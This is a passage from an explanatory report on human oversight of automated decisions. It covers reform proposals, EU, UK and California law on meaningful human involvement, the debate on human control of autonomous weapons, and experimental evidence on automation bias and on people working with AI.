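In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm proves in rigorous, open tests. The algorithm can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If only one of these conditions holds, people should decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that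 it helps them. If neither holds, people should decide alone. The benefits agency might let software check the arithmetic in a claim, for example, but not judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency should keep monitoring, for instance to see whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another. None of the policies in Green's survey required a test of people and algorithm together before adoption.

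The second stage is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which makes city departments report on the surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses each report at a public meeting and votes on it. National agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded. If a system later did harm, the public could then ask why the agency's leaders had adopted it, not only why an officer had failed to stop it. Green would not excuse staff completely, but would blame them less if nobody had shown that they could oversee the system.

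Laux also wants evidence, but adds safeguards in case the overseers themselves fail. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which people can trust a government more safely when elections and courts guard against bad officials. For AI, this means distrusting both the reviewers who influence decisions and the auditors who check them later, because either group may lack skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability through the courts, and transparency. For example, an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may be lenient, so companies should have to change auditors periodically. The drawback is that a new auditor knows less about the system.

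Laux is also more cautious than Green about what tests can settle. A test can reveal a gap between groups, but someone still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. In the podcast, Laux imagines a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a developer's fairness threshold of 80%. A recruiter might still think four and three are close enough, since nobody can invite a fraction of a candidate.

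The citizens' panels called for regulators, outside audits and continual evaluation, which fits well with both proposals. But while the Australian jurors wanted evidence that a medical system performs at least as well as current care, Green would also test the system together with the people who oversee it. The panels also relied more on independent bodies, whereas Green wants elected representatives or the public to approve each important use. A citizens' panel could take part in such a review, although an agency that chose the questions and the experts could steer the result.

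### Whether proper oversight leaves any savings

The main objection to most of these reforms is that they use up the staff time agencies hoped to save by automating. Suppose a benefits file took 30 minutes before the system arrived and takes eight now. If officers have to judge each case before they see the system's score, they may need nearly 30 minutes again. They also need training, and some practice without the system to keep the skills to question it. Laux admits that testing every oversight policy would be slow and "very costly", while checklists are quick and cheap.

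*Counting the Bandages* uses an example to give a rough idea of when full checking saves time. Each lookup takes three minutes, so checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore saves time only if more than 27 in 600 drafts, or 4.5%, contain an error. As a system improves, the share of drafts with errors may fall below 4.5%, and full checking then takes more time than it saves.

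The result depends on whose losses the agency counts. An agency may spend ten hours correcting a wrong suspension, but the claimant may have gone a month without money for food. If the agency treated that loss as equal to 100 hours, full checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.45%. A saving that exists only because claimants bear the losses from mistakes is a weak argument for automation, and under Green's proposal an agency would have to defend it in public. Reformers can accept that proper oversight of some decisions leaves no savings, and that the agency should not buy the system to save money in those cases.

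For other decisions, it may be enough to review fewer cases more carefully. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that picks out the outputs most in need of human attention. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar approach for the main US food benefit programme, in which AI flags payments that look wrong and people check them. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 would do so if they also kept some ordinary review of other cases. If it flagged all of them, the numbers would rise only to 21 and 27, because it cannot detect some kinds of error. Selective review can therefore save work, but an agency that stops checking unflagged cases will miss those errors. The rates in the simulation are assumptions, so an agency would need to measure its own before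 deciding how many officers it could spare.

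## Can a rule say what meaningful human involvement is?

Testing reviewers on real cases, as the reformers want, can take months. A court or regulator usually has to settle the seemingly simpler question of whether a person really took part in a particular decision. The test for this can be precise or vague, and both have drawbacks. People can meet a precise test without thinking. If a rule demands a signature, they will sign, and if it demands two minutes per file, they can leave the file open for two minutes. A vague test, such as "meaningful" involvement, is harder to satisfy mechanically, but honest organisations can't be sure they comply and careless ones can always argue that they do.

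Suppose a company advertises a job and receives 600 applications. Software scores them all and shows a recruiter the 20 highest. She has the authority to change the list, but she reads it, sees nothing odd and approves it after two minutes. The software then invites those 20 people to interview and rejects the other 580. She would satisfy a rule that requires a human signature, and also one that requires two minutes of review, if it applied to the list as a whole.

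### What counts as a token gesture in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts "solely" automated decisions but does not use the words "meaningful human involvement". Explainers such as *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) now define an automated decision as one that lacks it. The idea comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's results to people without any real influence on the outcome. To be meaningfully involved, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave much the same advice while the UK was still in the EU, and added in a 2019 post that reviewers must "weigh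 up" and interpret a recommendation.

The recruiter has authority and may well be competent, but she never saw the 580 applications that failed, so she could not assess them. Spending two hours on the list would not have helped, because it contained only the people who had done well. The guidelines are concerned with what happened to each individual, and each rejected applicant received a result that no person had considered. The company would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that choosing 20 people out of 600 is a single decision and that she approved it.

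A ruling of the EU's Court of Justice shifted attention from the reviewer to the system's output. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A person who had been refused credit by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the agency would not count as having decided and the lender would not usually know how the score was calculated.

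On this reasoning, a bank employee's final signature does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The same could apply to the recruiter's ranking if an outside firm supplies it and the company interviews hardly anyone else. The Court ruled only on credit scores, but its reasoning does not seem specific to credit. It did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A lender that follows the score 99% of the time presumably draws strongly on it, but one that follows it 70% of the time is a harder case.

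In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically blocking drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". If nobody took part, the Dutch authority did not have to decide how much participation is enough, so this case does not settle that question either. *Automated Decision-Making*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, infers that routinely approving a system's recommendation would probably not suffice, which fits the guidelines but goes further than the facts of the case. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000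 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

### The UK's definition and the regulator's draft

Since February 2026, British law has counted a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put this wording into the UK GDPR for most organisations and into the *Data Protection Act 2018* for the police and other law enforcement bodies.

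The statute doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. With Parliament's approval, a minister may also make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This could give recruiters a clear answer, but a government that wanted more automation could use the same power to specify that a two-minute check is enough.

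The ICO has tried to supply the missing content. Its older guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, treated a process as solely automated if it excluded "any human influence on the outcome". The draft of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, asks for more. The person involved should:

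- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The draft expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The person involved must act before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. The law firm Slaughter and May sees a new emphasis on the capacity of the person involved.

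The recruiter fails this test because the company rejected 580 people before anyone had looked at them. Suppose the company then makes her open all 600 files, and she spends 15 seconds on each, or two and a half hours in total. She has a certificate from a training course, a written policy allows her to promote or demote anyone, and the software logs every file she opens. She now formally meets almost every criterion on the list. It is still unclear whether anybody can take an applicant's data into account in 15 seconds while looking at the score, and the draft sets no minimum time. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so it could still find her involvement inadequate, but the company could not be sure in advance whether it would.

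The ICO's own example of meaningful involvement is a much easier case. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager can understand lateness without the machine. A ranking that combines dozens of traits is harder to assess, and the ICO warns that reviewers may find it difficult to explain or challenge the results of complex profiling. This difficulty is a sensible reason for the law to mention profiling, but it also means that the people who most need a reviewer may get one who can do little for them.

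The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish a final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still describes the changes as under consultation. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 9 November.

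Organisations largely decide for themselves whether their systems count as automated decision-making. In figures the ICO collected for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. Many call their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO takes this to mean that people remain involved to some extent, and in another survey 84% of organisations said they check automated outputs. But the ICO also reports that practice varies widely, and according to Chambers, it found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

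The category of automated decision-making is loose even in official statistics. The ICO reports that 55% of AI applications in British finance involve automated decision-making, but that only 2% are fully autonomous. That gap would be hard to explain if the firms surveyed were using the definition in the ICO's guidance. They were probably counting systems that have a person somewhere in the process.

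### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in binding rules. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

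An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. The change matters for a careful recruiter who is strongly influenced by an automated ranking. The draft rules would have applied to that ranking however well she did her job, whereas under the final version her careful analysis takes it outside the rules. The Court of Justice's approach in SCHUFA is closer to the draft.

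| Test | What matters | The recruiter sees 20 of 600 applicants | The recruiter opens all 600 files for 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Real influence by someone with authority and competence | The 580 rejections are solely automated | Unclear; she may be applying the ranking routinely |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the user draws on the score | The ranking may itself be the decision | The same, if she hardly ever departs from it |
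| UK draft guidance | Capable review of every person's case before the decision applies | She fails for the 580 | She passes on paper, if 15 seconds is enough to consider the data |
| California's rules | Analysis of the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | She fails for the 580 | Unclear whether 15 seconds allows any analysis |

A company that fails needs one of Article 22's exceptions in the EU, whereas the UK and California generally ask only for safeguards.

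### The same problem in weapons

Governments have argued over similar wording for weapons since 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Roff and Moyes start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The recruiter who approves a list because the software produced it is in much the same position.

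A US Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023, instead requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander who switches on a ship's missile defences, knowing what they will fire at and where, has exercised judgment even if nobody approves each shot. That might not satisfy a strict reading of "control over individual attacks".

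In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A weapon fails this condition if it attacks a school bus because the bus's heat resembles a lorry's. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and properly appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

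Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts. If the recruiter's software ranked people by their ability to do the job, and somebody at the company understood it well enough to answer for the results, both conditions could hold without her two-minute review. If it marked people down for a career break irrelevant to the job, her approval would not make it meet the tracking condition. The ICO's draft takes the opposite view, because it does not count designing a system as involvement in a decision. The philosophical account better explains why a nominal reviewer is worthless, but it is hard to turn into a rule, since an inspector would first have to decide which reasons are relevant.

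Diplomats have tried to write a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts worked on a common text from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to secure it. These included limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and preventing it from changing its mission significantly without a person's involvement.

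Under this draft, a weapon could count as autonomous even if its target parameters were set in advance. But the experts, unlike the ICO, accepted limits set beforehand as part of human control. This is closer to having a human over the loop, and to what some members of the Belgian panel accepted for defence.

At the experts' final session, which began on 31 August 2026, much of the argument was about the chair's decision to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records how governments responded. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. In its view, people could also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits or the decision to activate it. The UK said that judgement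 must be human but that human control is only one of the kinds of control an armed force needs. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one.

Delegations also disagreed about substance. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that a person probably can't intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. Bangladesh feared that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement remote or procedural. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a position between these, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It regarded the listed measures as a minimum, whereas Canada did not think they were all obligatory.

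The experts adopted their report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but it lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Those qualities help a commander foresee what a weapon will do, so the commitment to human judgment is considerably harder to check without them. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated just before the adoption that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A government can therefore support the sentence on human control without changing its practice.

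In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. On 21 November they agreed that government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and that the experts will make recommendations on that. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the US and Russia opposed one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members settled on "develop". Three days before the decision, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged governments to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Thirteen years after the phrase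 came into use, governments still have not agreed on what it requires.

### Wording, evidence or purpose

Better wording would solve only a small part of this problem. The EU guidelines, the UK draft and California's rules use different words for similar ideas, and all three cover the recruiter who sees only 20 names. A rule can require that a person sees the case, has the power to change the result and acts before it takes effect. An inspector can check each of these requirements. Together they rule out the emptiest kinds of human involvement, but no such list can guarantee that the person pays attention.

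The main difficulty with requiring attention is proving it. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those cases, and a careless one approves everything. Over 50 files, the perfect reviewer would override one on average. But there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none of the 50 scores is wrong, in which case the two reviewers' records are identical. Over 200 files, that chance falls to about 2%. An auditor therefore needs hundreds of similar decisions, and even then a few overrides prove little, because a careless reviewer could change some scores at random. The SCHUFA test has a weakness for the same reason. A bank whose staff check every file properly will still follow an accurate score almost always, so it may appear to draw strongly on the score.

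The organisation holds most of this evidence, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered an earlier case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and the court regarded their part as little more than symbolic. A court can apply a vague standard fairly firmly if the firm has to produce the proof. In the 2026 case the parties dispute an even more basic fact, which no definition of "meaningful" would settle. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the regulator found that a computer had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, whereas Uber maintains that it never automated such decisions.

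For weapons, the main difficulty is a real disagreement about why a human should be involved. If the purpose is to keep attacks within the law, limits on targets, area and time may serve it better than a person who has three seconds to press a button. But those limits are not enough, however reliable the weapon, if the purpose is to have a human decide whether someone dies. Panama's delegate spoke of a moral red line and of the need to know who is legally responsible for a war crime. Governments that want to keep their existing weapons also have an interest in wording that permits them, so they may dispute the purpose partly to avoid giving those weapons up.

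Data protection law contains a less explicit version of the same disagreement. The ICO's refusal to accept spot checks makes sense if every applicant is owed a person's consideration. It makes less sense if the aim is to reduce mistakes, because a company might catch more of them by examining 60 rejections closely than by opening 600 files for 15 seconds each. Lawmakers could write a more precise rule if they stated its purpose. To make sure people are heard, the rule could require the company to let applicants speak to the recruiter before it rejects them, which is easy to verify. To reduce mistakes, it could limit wrongful rejections and require the kind of testing the reformers propose.

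## Do reviewers catch the system's errors? Evidence from experiments

To reduce mistakes, human reviewers have to correct more of them than they add. Experiments can measure both, because the experimenter usually knows the right answers. In most experiments, people catch some of the system's errors but accept others that they would have avoided without seeing its output. Whether review helps on balance depends heavily on how accurate the system is.

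### Why a better system is harder to review

The critics' condition for useful review also yields the error rate that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision, with *e* again for the system's error rate, *c* for the share of errors corrected and *s* for the share of right outputs spoiled, it is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The first part covers errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers errors the reviewer introduced. Take a reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors and spoils only 2% of its right outputs, a better record than that of the reviewer in the earlier example. In 1,000 cases, the results are as follows:

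| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 86% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 74% |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |

Review cuts a 10% error rate to 6.8% but raises a 1% error rate to about 2.5%. The break-even error rate is *s* ÷ (*c* + *s*), or about 3.8%, where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *s* is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. Below that rate, most of the reviewer's overrides are mistakes. With the best system in the table, which has a 1% error rate, four overrides in five are wrong. A reviewer who still caught half of that system's errors could spoil no more than about one in 200 of its right outputs without raising the error rate.

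Real reviewers of good systems may do worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that they still catch half of the errors. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, so those that remain are probably harder to see. Errors also become rarer, and long runs of correct outputs give reviewers little reason to stay suspicious. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, an officer who reviews 50 files a day would meet one error every two days. If the officer catches only a quarter of the errors, the break-even point rises from 3.8% to 7.4%.

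### What hundreds of comparisons found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To combine accuracy scores with other measures of performance, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of scores.

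People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. So on the measures the researchers chose, the average experiment would have had better results using only the better of the two.

The average combines gains and losses. When the person alone was better than the system, the combination outperformed both, exceeding the person's results by 0.46. When the system alone was better, adding the person worsened its results by 0.54. In more than 95% of the comparisons, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, as the loan officer does.

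Two tasks from a single experiment show the difference. In both, participants came from the same pool, used the same screen and worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they must have replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would be a problem for the typical agency Green describes, which buys a system because it outperforms the staff who will check it.

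The technology in those experiments is now dated, and few of them involved systems that generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. By 26 October 2026 their collection held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one. The results followed the same pattern: people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

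The new figures have some limitations. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step. The collection also combines results on accuracy, speed and creative quality, and many of its tasks have little to do with reviewing decisions. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many probably tested models weaker than current ones. Still, two almost separate bodies of research have found results in the same direction.

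Combining people and AI gave better results when they handled different parts of a task, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits a suspicion from their earlier study, in which people and systems nearly always each made the whole decision, one after the other. Most laws on human review are also written for that arrangement.

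The first of the two comparisons measures how much an AI helps its users, which is easy to mistake for evidence about oversight. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, physicians gave a correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without an AI assistant (65%) and in 105 of 140 with one (75%). After statistical adjustment the gain was about 12 percentage points, though it could plausibly be as small as 3 or as large as 23. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a tool, but to learn how well its physicians supervise the AI, it would have to look separately at the consultations in which the AI was wrong.

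### What people do with a wrong answer

In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and with a two-week break between. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone, about 91%.

The study's counts provide all three quantities in the formula. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those readings, and they went wrong in only 0.7% of the readings in which the AI was right. Their overall error rate was therefore 3.6%. If both of the clinicians' rates stayed the same, their review would reduce errors as long as the AI's error rate was above about 1%.

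Yet the same data contain many cases of automation bias. On the scans that the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right 77% of the time when working alone, ten points more than with its advice. In 132 readings, a clinician who had made the correct diagnosis alone changed to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. These changes, some of them by specialists, accounted for 45.5% of all the mistakes that remained. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on a system is unlikely to reveal much.

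The clinicians worked under favourable conditions. The experimenters told them how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to depend on it. The screen displayed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis and the patient's history, which the AI did not use. The researchers estimated from the same readings that hiding the AI's opinion where it was most likely to mislead would remove about 42% of the automation bias, but they did not test this on new readings. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding outputs helps when the person is better than the system, but showing everything works better when the system is better than the person.

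*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists often misread mammograms after a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

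These radiologists had to choose a category on a scale of suspicion, a judgment that a suggestion can sway more easily than a choice between torn and intact. The experimenters also invented the errors, which may look more plausible than a real system's. The result is better evidence that trained people can follow bad advice in most cases than that they normally do.

In another mammography experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Apparently they missed more cancers because they looked less closely, not because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI. Full legal authority to override the AI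 would not help a reader who has not noticed its error.

Experience only partly protects people from the system's errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of scans for collapsed lungs, concludes from earlier research that junior doctors gain the most from a correct alert and lose the most from a wrong one. A hospital that lets only senior doctors use the system would avoid some harm but give up much of the benefit. Practice with the system may not help people catch its errors either. In an experiment its researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

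### Why a second opinion can make a diagnosis worse

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why extra information can hurt doctors' judgments, when in principle it should never hurt a doctor who uses it properly. They paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. Medical records rarely settle such diagnoses, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

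The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were confident.

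Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it leads the doctor to raise the probability to 67%. The AI also gives 67%. If the two estimates were independent, each would double the odds, taking them from even to four to one, or 80%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability is still 67%. A doctor who raises it to 80% may treat a healthy patient.

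The second mistake is the damaging one. In the researchers' model, a doctor whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, but less than they could. So telling doctors to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix the problem.

These radiologists relied on the AI too little, while those in the mammogram experiment relied on it far too much. The designs probably explain part of the difference, since this experiment used a real system's probabilities and the mammogram experiment used firm suggestions after a spell of perfect advice. The two findings are also compatible, because a person can use a system too little over hundreds of cases and still follow it in cases where it is wrong.

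Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the AI had no access to it. This supports the Belgian panel's belief that a doctor who knows the patient has something to add. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own information, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. Only a minority of patients would be best served by a radiologist working with the AI, which is what most people picture when they hear that AI should assist doctors. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably handle more cases alone.

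### Overseers and discriminatory advice

European lawmakers expected overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The European Commission's own research centre tested whether they do. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Germany and Italy play the part of applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for work, then received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained systems to predict who would do well. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

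In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done the sums or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told those with the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

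Even with the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair system showed no gender preference, while those using the generic system favoured men. Italians were also at a disadvantage under the generic system, and the fair system did not remove the existing bias by nationality.

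All this happened although nobody followed the systems very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals picked that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always agreeing with the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Frequent overrides do not prove good oversight, because someone who decides by tossing a coin will also correct about half of a system's wrong outputs, while spoiling about half of the right ones.

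Some features of the experiment may have worked against the overseers. The researchers paid them for picking strong performers but not for treating people equally, and in the researchers' tests the generic systems predicted performance better than the fair ones. Before the choices began, the researchers also asked everyone which gender and nationality they preferred, which could have led them to consider those traits. But employers reward performance too, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system. The centre is part of the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, and its summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and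 may even perpetuate it.

### A trial in which people and AI did better together

The best evidence on the other side comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

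| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, with no increase in false alarms.

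The last row of the table shows the result of the trial's main test. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, but the headline about a 12% cut overstates this result. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the new method was not worse by more than 20%, and it did. The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger.

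MASAI does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks. It tested a different arrangement, in which a radiologist read every scan rather than just approving the AI's conclusions, and the AI's score determined which scans got a second reading. This comes close to what both the Australian and the Belgian panels wanted for medicine, since the new method did at least as well as current care and a doctor remained involved in every case. The trial took place in a working screening programme, with real patients and two years of follow-up, which makes its evidence much stronger than that of most experiments in this field.

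### Whether doctors stay competent

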